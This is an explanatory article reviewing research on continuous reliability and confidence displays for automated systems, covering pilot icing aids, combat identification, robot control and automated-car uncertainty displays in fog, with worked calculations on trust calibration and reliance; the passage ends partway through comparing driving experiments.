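# Continuous displays of an AI system's reliability and their effect on trust and reliance

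## What a reliability display is and what it is meant to do

A continuous reliability display is an indicator that stays in view while a person works with an automated system and changes as the system's reliability changes. It may be a gauge, a percentage, a row of bars or a label such as "low". Researchers have tested these displays with pilots, drivers and drone operators. The displays are usually meant to get people to rely on the system when it works well and step in when it doesn't.

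Suppose a drone photographs a road and software looks for potholes in the pictures. In clear weather the software judges 95 out of 100 pictures correctly, and a gauge on the operator's screen shows 95%. When fog turns the pictures grey, the gauge drops to 55%. The gauge is meant to help the operator decide whether to leave each picture to the software or inspect it in person.

Without help, people rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe examples of both in *Trust in automation* (2004), the most cited work on the subject. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit. The crew showed over-trust, which means expecting more of a system than its reliability warrants,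 while the mill operators showed under-trust, which means expecting less. Over-trust often comes first. According to Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, people commonly assume that a machine is perfect before they have watched it work, and their trust drops quickly once they see it err. Users with no display therefore learn where a system is weak mainly after it has failed.

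Reliability here means how often the system is right, or completes its task, under given conditions. Anyone with enough past cases and the correct answers can measure it. Confidence is the system's own estimate of the chance that it is right, either at the moment or on a particular output. Uncertainty is the remainder, so 80% confidence means 20% uncertainty. Outside the laboratory, a live display usually has to rely on confidence because nobody yet knows whether the current output is right. This works if the confidence is well calibrated, meaning that outputs marked 80% are right about 80% of the time. If it is poorly calibrated, the display misleads users, especially those who believe it most. In an experiment, the researcher can avoid this problem by fixing the system's success rate and setting the display to match.

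Reliability information can also reach a user in other forms, which serve different purposes. An average stated once ("this software is right 75% of the time") helps someone decide whether to use the software at all, but not when to stop. A live reading describes current conditions, but the user has to remember to check it. A score attached to each output appears alongside what the user has to judge, and can distinguish an easy picture from a hard one in the same fog. An alert appears only when some threshold is crossed, so it demands less attention but doesn't show variation on either side of the threshold. A trust calibration cue is a type of alert that appears only when the user's behaviour suggests over-trust or under-trust.

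Papers in this field often describe a reliability display as increasing "system transparency". In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) define transparency as how well an interface lets an operator understand an automated agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. They sort this information into three levels. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions, level 2 covers its reasoning and constraints, and level 3 covers its projected results, including the likelihood of success and the uncertainty of the projection. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) cite that definition and describe the always-visible reliability indicator in their drone simulator as a way to increase transparency. Such an indicator provides part of Chen's level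 3 but none of level 2, so the operator can see that the software is performing badly but not why.

Early work on trust calibration defined transparency as continuously providing information about uncertainty, confidence or reliability, according to *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (2025). The chest X-ray experts in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) wanted to know not only how certain the software was, but also why it flagged a finding and where it was likely to fail. Chen and colleagues stress that they do not expect transparency to raise trust, and that it should lower trust where the system is unreliable. For example, a gauge should make operators more doubtful in fog if the system is less reliable there.

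### Trust, reliance and what makes trust appropriate

In this literature, trust is the user's expectation that the system will do the task well, and reliance is the act of accepting its output or leaving the task to it. In Lee and See's account, information about the system shapes the user's beliefs, which shape trust, which in turn shapes the intention to rely. The user acts on that intention if circumstances allow. Lee and See therefore write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance.

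People may trust a system without relying on it, or rely on it without trusting it. An operator may trust the software but do the job by hand because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so isn't worth the effort. Another may think poorly of the software but use it because there is no better option. Reliance also depends as much on self-confidence as on trust. Someone who expects the software to be right 60% of the time will sensibly rely on it if they expect to be right only 50% of the time themselves. In a 1994 experiment, Bauhs and Cooke found that information about an expert system improved users' sense of how reliable it was but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice, as reported in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023).

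Lee and See describe three properties of appropriate trust. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's capability. (In "well-calibrated confidence", the word instead describes the system's own numbers.) Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular time. With high functional specificity, an operator trusts the software on potholes and doubts it on hairline cracks. With high temporal specificity, trust changes from moment to moment with what the software can do.

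If clear weather and fog are equally common, and the pothole software succeeds 95% of the time in clear weather and 55% in fog, its average success rate is 75%. An operator who expects 75% in all weather has trust that is correct on average but useless for deciding when to take over. A second operator expects 80% in clear weather and 70% in fog. This operator's trust has some temporal specificity, because it rises and falls with the software's reliability, but poor resolution, because it changes by only 10 points when reliability changes by 40. Telling either operator the long-run average would change nothing, since both already have it right. A live reading is meant to show them how reliable the software is in current conditions.

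### From the display to the action

For a gauge to change what happens, a chain of things has to go right. Lee and See's model runs from display to belief, trust, intention and reliance. For a reliability reading it helps to cut the chain a little differently:

1. The user notices the reading. This competes with the work itself, and Chen and colleagues expect workload to rise as an interface carries more information.
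2. The user understands it. A gauge at 55% looks half full, yet on a yes-or-no question a coin toss gets 50%. Bars or colours leave even more to guesswork.
3. The user believes it. Software that is right 55% of the time will still get three pictures in a row right about one time in six, and an operator who has just watched that happen may decide that the gauge is broken.
4. The user compares it with their own ability. A reading of 55% is a reason to take over only for someone who does better than 55% in the same fog, and the gauge shows only one side of that comparison.
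5. The user acts, which costs time and effort.

A failure at almost any of these points looks the same to an observer, who sees the reading drop and the user carry on as before. But the failures need quite different remedies, since making the gauge brighter will not help a user who saw the reading and didn't believe it.

### When switching can improve results

Even a user who gets all five steps right may gain nothing. Write a(s) for the automation's success rate in state s (clear weather, say, or fog) and m(s) for the person's success rate in the same state. Write E for the average over states, weighted by how common each one is. A person who knows the averages but never the current state can do no better than pick the stronger party and stick with it, which yields the larger of E[a] and E[m]. A person who always knows the state can pick the stronger party each time, which yields E[max(a,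 m)]. The most that a display of the state can add to the best fixed policy is therefore

E[max(a, m)] − max(E[a], E[m]).

This is a simple case of the value of rational complementation, which *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines as the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees the available information, minus the payoff of the human alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher.

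The table works it through for two operators of the pothole software. One is steady in all weathers and the other struggles in fog.

| | Clear | Fog | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| Steady operator alone | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Steady operator, switching to whichever is better | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |
| Fog-prone operator alone | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Fog-prone operator, switching to whichever is better | 95% | 55% | 75% |

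The steady operator scores 75% by always relying on the software, 80% by never relying on it and 87.5% by switching, so perfect knowledge of the state adds up to 7.5 points over never relying. For the fog-prone operator, it adds nothing over always relying, because the software performs better in both states. Taking over in fog seems the right response to a falling gauge, but it lowers this operator's score. The operator would get 95% in clear weather and 50% in fog, an average of 72.5%.

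There is a gain only if the automation does better than the person in some states and the person does better in others. A decline in the automation's performance is not enough by itself. The gain equals the smaller of two quantities: the improvement from having the person take over where the automation is weaker, and the improvement from using the automation where it is stronger, each weighted by how often those states occur. The average gain is therefore small if the automation is rarely the weaker of the two. If fog came on one day in twenty, the steady operator would succeed 93% of the time by always relying on the automation and 94.25% of the time by switching. That small difference could still matter a great deal if the failures were crashes, in which case a and m should stand for payoffs instead of success rates.

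The formula overstates the display's value in some respects and understates it in another. It assumes an accurate reading, handovers without effort or delay, and a gauge that takes no attention. It also attributes to the display everything the user learns about the state, although an operator can often see the fog directly. But it also assumes that users know the averages, and real users often don't. Someone who inspects every picture by hand, when relying on the system throughout would do better, could gain from a display even where the formula gives zero.

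Experimenters can unintentionally choose a task in which a reliability display has little or no room to help. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from a model. The model was so consistently better than the people that an ideal user who combined both judgements would barely have beaten the model alone. Guo and colleagues conclude that the design was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI do better together. If a display were tested under such conditions and had no effect, we would learn very little about displays.

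### How researchers measure calibration

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people to rate it, but a rating alone can't show whether that trust is warranted. It has to be compared with the system's performance. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 938 people about face recognition for policing and biometric payment, treats "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of over-trust, not as the best score. Asking people whether their trust is well calibrated doesn't solve the problem. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026), a survey of 342 AI users in South Korea, found that people who trusted their system more also felt surer that their trust matched its performance. Someone who badly over-trusted a system would presumably feel the same, and Rehman acknowledges that the survey had no independent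 evidence of how well the systems worked.

Behaviour offers more to count. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and found these measures in use, often several in one study:

| Measure | What it captures | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Decision accuracy | How often the final decision is correct | 16 |
| Agreement fraction | How often the user agrees with the advice | 8 |
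| Switch fraction | How often the user changes an initial decision after seeing the advice | 8 |
| Over-reliance | Following incorrect advice | 13 |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting correct advice | 8 |
| Relative AI reliance | Moving from a wrong first answer to correct advice | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | Keeping a correct first answer against wrong advice | 9 |

Agreement and switching measure how much people rely on the software, but not whether they should have. The two relative measures are better because they exclude cases where the person and the software happened to agree. However, they only work if the user commits to an answer before seeing the advice, a procedure that 20 of the 22 studies used. A driver in a moving car gives no first answer, so reliance there has to be defined by who has control and for how long.

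Over-reliance rates also count bad luck as over-reliance. An operator who accepts the AI's answer whenever the display reads 95% will accept a wrong answer for about one picture in twenty, and each of those counts as over-reliance even though nothing on the screen gave a reason to doubt it. Guo and colleagues point out that case-by-case scoring can produce contradictions. Teams that do worse than the AI alone look as if they rely on it too little, while the same data, scored answer by answer, show them accepting too much bad advice.

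Benk and Sokol (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They argue that trust calibration and appropriate reliance are different concepts, yet studies measure them in largely the same way, by varying how good the system is and recording how often people follow it. Suppose the fog-prone operator correctly believes that the software is right 55% of the time in fog, and also knows that unaided inspection would be right only 50% of the time. The operator keeps relying on the software. Both the trust and the choice are right, but a study designed on the assumption that reliance should fall with the gauge would record over-trust. Mehrotra and colleagues cite an early study that already mixed the two concepts, defining trust calibration as the relation between user reliance and system reliability and leaving out the user's attitude.

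It is best to define reliance precisely and not infer trust from it, and the framework of Guo and colleagues largely does this. They count reliance only where the person and the AI disagree, then compare the person's performance with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They divide the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions.

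A rough calculation with the drone shows why the split is useful. The steady operator who relies on the software whenever the weather is clear and never in fog scores 87.5%. Another equally skilled operator also relies on it half the time but picks the occasions at random, and scores 77.5%, which is worse than ignoring the software altogether. Both rely on it equally often, so the ten-point difference is all discrimination loss. A live reading ought to reduce that kind of loss, and a study that reported only how often people relied on the software would miss it. The split also changed the interpretation of real data. Bansal and colleagues had blamed over-reliance when explanations failed to help people answer law-school admission questions. The reanalysis found that people did rely too much, but that this accounted for very little of the loss. Most of it came from accepting the AI's answers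 on the wrong questions.

Benk and Sokol answer that the framework works only for decisions where the options and outcomes are already known and people agree on what counts as success. That seems right, though this limit hardly matters for detecting potholes, since a picture either contains one or doesn't. It matters more when a chatbot gives advice on an open question, and Raees and Papangelis note that most existing measures come from tasks with a fixed correct answer.

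The reply leaves part of the objection unanswered, because a better account of reliance still does not measure trust. An operator who ignores a falling gauge may disbelieve it or may only doubt their own judgment. To find out which, an experimenter would have to interrupt the task and ask the operator to estimate how often the software is currently right and how often they would be right themselves. Few working settings would tolerate the interruption, and Okamura and Yamada reject self-report for applied use for that reason.

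## Pilots, soldiers and robot operators shown a live reliability reading

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) used a flight simulator to test whether a live reading of an automated aid's confidence helps pilots cope with ice. They counted the pilots' mistakes and asked them how accurate they thought the aid was.

Ice can make an aircraft stall: air stops flowing smoothly over the wings or tail, and the pilot starts to lose control. The right recovery depends on where the ice is. After a wing stall the pilot lowers the nose and adds power, but a tailplane stall requires pulling the nose up and retracting the flaps. Confusing the two makes things worse, so an aid that diagnoses where the ice is can do a lot of good or harm.

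The aid in this experiment used a neural network, a kind of software that learns patterns from examples. Deters, Dimock and Selig (2006) describe a system of the same general type, which senses ice building up and determines its effects on the aircraft. McGuirl and Sarter had two groups of 15 instructor pilots, and each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other saw a "confidence trend display", which showed the aid's current confidence and how it had changed over time (Taylor, 2022, *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*). The history is useful because a reading of 60% means something different after a fall from 90% than after a rise from 30%.

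The pilots with the live reading had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. That last result is a little odd, because the other group already knew the aid's overall reliability. Perhaps people forget a number they hear once, or judge the aid by a few memorable failures instead.

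Both groups of pilots had the aid and knew something about its reliability, so the updating probably made the difference. Because no group went without the aid, the results don't show whether an imperfect aid with a confidence display is better than none.

### When advice is worse than no advice

In a related icing experiment with 27 pilots, nine flew unaided, nine had a status display that described the icing condition, and nine had a command display that told them what to do. Each flew 20 simulated approaches. Accurate information from either display improved the pilots' handling of the ice. With inaccurate information, they performed worse than the unaided pilots, and the harm was greatest with command displays and with unfamiliar kinds of icing. Inaccurate commands may have done more harm because a command such as "pull up" is harder to check than a status such as "ice on the tailplane",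 which a pilot can compare with how the aircraft is behaving.

This is where an average stops being useful. Let G be the benefit of following correct advice, compared with having no aid, and L the loss from following incorrect advice. If p is the chance that the advice is right this time, following it pays only when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which is the same as

p > L / (G + L).

Suppose a pilot gains 1 point when following the aid leads to a right recovery and loses 3 points when it leads to a wrong one. The pilot should then follow the aid only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. A pilot who knows only that the aid is right 80% of the time should therefore always follow it, which gains an average of 0.2 points per encounter. But the aid might be 95% reliable in two-thirds of encounters and 50% reliable in the rest. Following it only in the 95% cases would gain an average of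 0.53 points across all encounters, provided that a pilot who ignores the aid does as well as one who never had it.

The average doesn't show which encounters to leave out, so it can't produce that improvement. Command displays further increase L, so following the aid makes sense only at a higher level of confidence.

The same reasoning may explain why pilots with the live reading reversed their first decision more often. Suppose a pilot follows the aid's diagnosis and the aircraft doesn't recover, which is three times as likely if the diagnosis is wrong. At 90% confidence, the odds that the diagnosis is right drop from 9:1 to 3:1, so persisting makes sense. At 60% confidence, they drop from 3:2 to 1:2, and the pilot should try the other recovery if wrongly switching is as harmful as wrongly persisting. A pilot who knows only the 80% average would get odds of 4:3 in both cases and persist.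 A live reading can therefore help both before and after the first decision, at least when there is time for a second attempt.

### A confidence bar and a misleading label

*The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009) tested McGuirl and Sarter's idea on a simpler task. Forty-one undergraduates saw simulated radar images for one second each and judged whether an enemy target was present. After most images, a detection aid displayed its confidence that there was a target as a bar marked 75%, 50% or 25%. The bar was well calibrated, as targets appeared in the stated percentage of images at each level.

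The students followed the bar closely. The table gives their averages for the clearer images, with 24 images at each level. The last column is a rough calculation from the published averages.

| Confidence shown | Images with a target | Images where students reported a target | Share of empty images where they reported one | Approximate number of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 18 | 18.4 | 63% | 3.8 |
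| 50% | 12 | 12.5 | 40% | 4.8 |
| 25% | 6 | 8.2 | 26% | 4.7 |

Spain and Bliss seem too harsh in treating the rising false alarm rate as a drawback of showing confidence and comparing it to automation bias, in which people let an automated cue replace their own examination of the evidence. When three images in four contain a target, a sensible observer should report one on weaker evidence, and will then be wrong about a larger share of the empty images. There are also fewer empty images, so the number of false alarms hardly changed. If anything, the students gave the bar too little weight. The averages imply that they were right about 70% of the time when it showed 75%, and they would have been right 75% of the time by reporting a target on every one of those images.

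Spain and Bliss described the aid to some students as an advanced "expert" system and to others as an obsolete "novice" one. With blurry images and a 75% reading, students reported a target 20.3 times out of 24 with the "expert" aid and 17.8 times with the "novice" one. At 50%, the gap was slightly wider (15.7 against 12.8). What students had heard about the aid affected how they interpreted the same reading. This does look like a mistake, because the confidence levels were equally accurate in both cases and students learned after every image whether they had been right.

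### Telling friend from foe

*Combat Identification (15au)*, a Canadian defence research report (Bryant, 2009), summarises three experiments by Wang, Neyedli, Jamieson and Hollands on a simulated identification aid for soldiers. Following bad advice from such an aid can lead a soldier to shoot a comrade. In the real device, a unit on the rifle sends a laser query and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. An answer identifies a friend, but no answer could mean an enemy, a neutral person or a friend without a working transponder. The soldier therefore needs to know how strongly the lack of an answer suggests an enemy.

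The researchers found earlier measures of reliance too vague, so they built one from signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity from response bias, where a simple count of errors mixes them together. Sensitivity is how well someone distinguishes enemies from friends, and response bias is how readily they shoot, whatever their sensitivity. The ideal bias depends on how common enemies are and how harmful each kind of error is, and the researchers could compare it with the bias people actually showed.

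For example, let h be the share of silent targets that are hostile, and suppose that shooting a friend and sparing an enemy are equally bad. A soldier should then hold fire only if the visual evidence favours "friend" by more than h/(1 − h) to one. If 80% of silent targets are hostile, the evidence has to favour "friend" by more than 4 to 1. If 60% are hostile, 1.5 to 1 is enough. Anyone who shoots more readily than this is over-relying on the silence, and anyone more reluctant is under-relying on it. (A realistic cost for shooting a friend would lower both thresholds.)

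In the first experiment, participants had difficulty working out the aid's reliability for themselves. When the researchers told them the true figure, their trust and reliance both became appropriate. This result is compatible with the case against averages, even though the figure was not a live reading. People need only a fixed figure to decide how much weight to give a signal whose reliability doesn't change, and the participants could combine that figure with what they saw of each target.

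The third experiment compared ways of displaying reliability on the aid itself. One display was a graphic that degraded and dimmed as reliability fell, and another showed reliability as a continuous proportion, like a gauge. The researchers also varied whether the reliability information was part of the identification signal or separate from it. The dimming graphic improved sensitivity, and combining reliability with the identification signal led to more appropriate reliance, probably because users could not then read the identification without also seeing how reliable it was. The dimming graphic's success is more surprising because it is less precise than a proportion, but someone watching a possible enemy may have little time for anything more exact.

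In the first experiment, people who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and people who trusted it tended to rely on it, but belief and reliance were not strongly correlated. Bryant takes this to suggest that trust acts as an intermediary between them. The results are consistent with that. For example, if belief and trust had a correlation of 0.6, as did trust and reliance, the correlation between belief and reliance would be only 0.36 if nothing else connected them. But this is weak evidence, because many other arrangements would produce similar numbers. In the second experiment, changing how the aid was activated and what form its feedback took altered people's trust but generally not their reliance.

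### A robot that signalled its confidence

In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013), people operated a robot whose reliability dropped at different points in a run. They could leave the driving to the robot or take more control themselves, and some of them saw an indicator of the robot's confidence. The indicator changed how they divided control with the robot, with no matching change in how much they trusted it.

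In the lecture slides *Designing Robots for Humans*, Holly Yanco, one of the paper's co-authors, says that operators with the indicator made better choices about when to use the robot's autonomy. They also switched modes more often and had a higher workload, and their trust was no different. Yanco recommends giving feedback only when the robot is failing.

Yanco lists 12 participants without the indicator (mean age 37) and 16 with it (mean age 22). Younger people might well switch modes more readily or find it easier to drive a robot by remote control, so age, rather than the indicator, may explain some of the difference between the groups. With groups this small, the study could also have missed a modest effect on trust.

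Even so, trust ratings may be slow to change. Desai and colleagues asked about trust during the runs as well as afterwards, and found that trust shows inertia and doesn't simply track the robot's performance from moment to moment. Ratings taken only at the end hid the trust that people lost when the robot failed early. An operator can take the controls as soon as confidence falls and hand them back a minute later without changing their general opinion of the robot. *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012), an earlier experiment from the same group, found that participants tied their trust more closely to their own actions than to the robot's performance. If that holds generally, operators' ratings of the robot partly reflect how well they think the run is going.

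Other work from the project makes the effect on trust less clear. Its final summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, reports that status feedback "can improve trust of a robot system but increases operator workload". The project produced 19 papers, so the summary may draw on a different experiment. *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly*, a later online study of a navigation task, also found that trust rose when a robot reported how well it expected to do. Participants also chose the level of autonomy more sensibly and performed better. Perhaps people think better of a robot that reports its limits. They could then trust its warnings more while expecting less of its driving, and a single trust score would not separate the two.

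Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, a survey of methods for shaping trust in autonomous systems, argue that designers should calibrate behaviour rather than trust. They cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback on a system's performance tended to raise people's reported trust, but their behaviour did not reflect it. This seems right for judging a display, where the stalls and the choice of driving mode matter more than the trust ratings. The ratings are still worth collecting because they may help explain why a display fails, but the robot and combat experiments both suggest that they are a poor substitute for observing behaviour.

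### Busy users and long use

Adding information to the screen may not always increase workload, as it did in the robot experiment. *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025) tested indicators that described the robot's surroundings in a mock disaster response. Participants reported a lower workload and were quicker to change the robot's level of autonomy when necessary. These indicators showed the state of the environment, not the robot's reliability, and may have saved operators the effort of working out what was around the robot. A confidence reading gives operators something else to monitor, and they still have to find out what is wrong.

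The effect of a continuous reliability display presumably depends on what else the user is doing. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots were reading about ice while trying to fly through it, so the display concerned a problem they were already dealing with. The robot operators had a separate camera task, and their pay depended partly on completing it. But the study compared operators with and without the indicator, so it doesn't show whether a heavier second task would have led them to stop checking it. To find out, an experimenter would have to vary the second task and the display independently. The question is pressing because Okamura and Yamada's drone operators kept relying on a failing system even with a continuous reliability indicator in view.

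Taylor's team drew on McGuirl and Sarter's work to build a prototype display for fighter pilots. It is meant for dogfights in which software flies the aircraft while the pilot handles other tasks and can take over at any time. The pilot's headset shows whether the aircraft is in an offensive, neutral or defensive position, along with an estimated chance of winning within the next 30 seconds. Pilots found the position indicator useful, though some wanted to see it only when they were on the defensive. The chance of winning was hard to compute, and Taylor notes that it is useful only if it is reliable.

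The software also reassessed the situation several times a second, faster than a person could follow, so the designers had to slow the display down. But a slower display takes longer to show a sudden drop in confidence. If it shows average confidence over the last ten seconds and the true value drops suddenly from 90% to 40%, the reading takes four seconds to fall to 70%. A pilot who planned to take over at 70% loses those four seconds, which might be tolerable in an icing encounter but too long in a dogfight.

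Long-term use is an even bigger gap in the research. Spain and Bliss's students finished in about an hour, and 28 simulated approaches are few compared with the number a pilot flies in a career. Experiments also have to pack in failures to get enough data, whereas an aid in regular service might go months without a serious one. Frequent failures keep the display useful, so people have a reason to look at it. After months of readings near 95%, a pilot might simply stop looking, or might learn which weather makes the aid unreliable and no longer need the display. Eye movements would look much the same in both cases, but only the second pilot would be ready for the next failure.

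## Drivers shown an automated car's uncertainty in snow and fog

The pilots who used McGuirl and Sarter's display were flying the aircraft, but a driver in a car with conditional automation can do something else while the system steers, brakes and overtakes. The driver must take control when the system reaches its limits. The car signals this with a takeover request, usually a sound and a flashing screen a few seconds before a possible crash. A driver who has been looking at a tablet must then look up, work out where the other cars are and steer around whatever the system couldn't handle. An uncertainty display is meant to bring the driver's attention back to the road before the takeover request.

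Three teams used driving simulators to test displays of an automated car's uncertainty. In *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving*, by Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013), 59 drivers rode through simulated snow, and some of them saw seven bars that filled up as the car's confidence rose. *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, by Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), tested a symbol of an uncertain face with open palms, which appeared when the situation was unclear. In *Automation Transparency*, by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), drivers saw an animated heartbeat that sped up from 50 to 140 beats per minute as fog thickened.

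| Experiment | Display | Takeovers with the display | Rated trust with the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helldin and colleagues | Seven bars | Faster | Lower on average |
| Beller and colleagues | Uncertain face, on or off | Longer time to collision when the automation failed | Higher |
| Kunze and colleagues | Heartbeat with a number, four levels | Longer minimum time to collision, no clear difference in speed | Lower in fog, the same in clear weather |

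Time to collision is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it, which gives the time until impact if that speed stays constant. Its minimum during a manoeuvre indicates how close the driver came to a crash.

Each display helped with takeovers in some way, but trust fell in one experiment and rose in another. Drivers with a display also watched the road less in Helldin's experiment but more in Kunze's. The heartbeat experiment comes first here because its results are the most detailed.

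### A heartbeat that followed the fog

Kunze and colleagues put 34 volunteers in a mock-up Land Rover facing three projection screens. Half of them saw the heartbeat display. The car drove itself at 70 mph along a two-lane motorway for 20 minutes, overtaking other traffic, while visibility varied between about 1,000 metres and 91 metres. Fog could plausibly make an automated car less certain because its droplets scatter the laser pulses that some of these cars use to sense their surroundings. The display converted visibility directly into a heart rate of 50, 80, 110 or 140 beats per minute. The team chose a heartbeat because people's hearts speed up under stress, and because a face with several degrees of worry would be hard to read at a glance.

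All the drivers practised for 30 to 40 minutes, with several emergencies, and heard beforehand that the system could fail. During the drive, they also had to look at a jumble of letters on a centre-console tablet and say whether it contained a blue letter or an S. This secondary task kept their eyes busy, as reading or typing would.

The automation failed only once, near the end of the drive and in the thickest fog. A car had stopped in the lane ahead and another was overtaking on the right at 89 mph, so the driver could not simply swerve. The automation switched off as it issued the takeover request, seven seconds before the car would have hit the stopped one. Kunze and colleagues used a single failure to give drivers the chance to become complacent, whereas many experiments repeat failures to collect more data.

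The minimum time to collision averaged 2.77 seconds for drivers with the heartbeat display and 1.64 seconds for drivers without it. Drivers with the display first touched the wheel or pedals 2.09 seconds after the alarm, compared with 2.36 seconds for the others, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The display apparently did little to speed up drivers' first response to the alarm, but it made what they did next safer.

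The paper also reported that drivers with the display swerved more gently. Their maximum lateral acceleration averaged 1.64 metres per second squared, against 2.45 for drivers without it. In a doctoral thesis later that year, *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, Kunze (2019) removed readings unconnected with the takeover, such as one taken 15 seconds after the alarm, when the car had already passed the obstacle. The averages became 2.02 and 2.28, and the difference was no longer significant. The longer time to collision is therefore the main evidence for safer takeovers.

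A rough calculation suggests that the extra second came from drivers already being aware of the traffic around them, rather than from seeing the stopped car sooner. At 70 mph, a car covers about 220 metres in seven seconds, but visibility was only 91 metres. If the simulated fog hid the stopped car beyond that distance, even a driver watching the road could not have seen it until about four seconds after the alarm. Watching the road beforehand could still reveal the overtaking car, and it meant the driver did not have to work out the situation from scratch.

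Kunze and colleagues also tested this kind of awareness directly by freezing the simulation midway through the drive, blanking the screens and asking four questions, such as which lane the car was in and whether other vehicles were nearby. Drivers with the display answered 46 of 68 questions correctly, and drivers without it answered 33 of 68. The reported p-value is 0.037, but the test treats all 136 answers as independent even though each driver gave four. A driver who hadn't looked up for a while would probably get several wrong, so the evidence is weaker than a p-value of 0.037 would normally indicate.

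The simulator did not let drivers take control before the alarm. Even if a pulse of 140 worried them, they could only watch and get ready. The experiment therefore tested whether the display changed drivers' attention, but not whether it would have led them to switch the automation off in time.

### What the drivers trusted and what they looked at

During the drive, the experimenter repeatedly asked what percentage of trust the drivers currently had in the system to drive safely. Without the display, the answers barely changed with the weather. With it, they fell as the fog thickened. Kunze's thesis gives these averages, along with the number of search tasks that drivers solved per minute:

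| Visibility | Pulse shown | Trust without display | Trust with display | Tasks without display | Tasks with display |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,006 m | 50 | 77% | 77% | 28.7 | 24.6 |
| 701 m | 80 | 72% | 63% | 27.8 | 19.6 |
| 396 m | 110 | 79% | 43% | 28.4 | 17.2 |
| 91 m | 140 | no rating | no rating | 27.5 | 14.4 |

These drivers distinguished between light and heavier fog, and changed how much they worked on the tablet to match. A display that only made people nervous would have lowered trust in clear weather too.

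Drivers with the display also looked at the road more in thick fog. In the last 80 seconds before the alarm, the road was clear for 40 seconds and then the fog was at its thickest for 40. Drivers with the display spent 14% of the clear period and 34% of the foggy period looking at the road, and their time on the tablet fell from 27% to under 7%. Drivers without it looked at the road for 10% of the clear period and 11% of the foggy period.

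Drivers without the display could see the fog through the windscreen, yet carried on much as before. Perhaps they were too busy with the tablet to notice it, since they looked at anything to do with driving only about once every ten seconds. Or they may have noticed the fog without realising that it made the car less reliable. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, which would call for different remedies. Drivers who don't notice the fog need a signal, while a sentence of instruction might be enough for those who don't know how fog affects the sensors.

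### The cost in gaze and effort

In the fog before the takeover request, the drivers spent about 12% of their gaze time on the display. Over 40 seconds, that is nearly five seconds, enough for a car at 70 mph to travel about 150 metres. Looking at the display did not leave them worse off than the group without one, who mostly looked at the tablet, but it still took their eyes off the road when the road mattered most.

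The display was meant to make drivers solve fewer search tasks in thick fog, but it had the drawback that they also solved fewer in clear weather. Even when the pulse was at its minimum, drivers with the display completed 24.6 tasks a minute, about 14% fewer than the 28.7 completed without it. A reading of 50 is valid only until it changes, so a driver who wants to catch the change has to keep looking. In the clear period before the alarm, drivers with the display glanced at the road or the instruments about once every 3.6 seconds.

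Drivers who were shown the car's uncertainty afterwards rated their effort at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 3.7 in the other group. They disliked having to check the display. Mental demand, frustration and the other workload ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, and the drivers' own heart rates did not follow the simulated one. Helldin's later thesis, *Transparency for future semi-automated systems*, reports a similar trade-off in several kinds of system. Transparency can improve performance and trust calibration, but it may also increase workload and slow decisions.

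In everyday driving, the display may demand more or less effort than these figures suggest. Kunze's volunteers were not paid for solving search tasks, so they lost nothing by skipping some. The robot operators in the experiment by Desai and colleagues had pay that depended on their second task, and a commuter trying to finish an email also has a reason to keep working. Such people might check the display less, which would save effort but reduce the benefit. Kunze and colleagues doubt that drivers would keep up this much monitoring over longer use, particularly if the car kept driving safely. Testing this would require experiments that follow drivers for weeks.

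### Why the experiments seem to disagree

In Helldin's study, drivers who were shown the car's uncertainty spent less time looking at the road but took over faster than drivers who weren't. In Kunze's study, drivers who were shown the uncertainty looked at the road more as it rose. Both results make sense if the display mainly affects when drivers look at the road.

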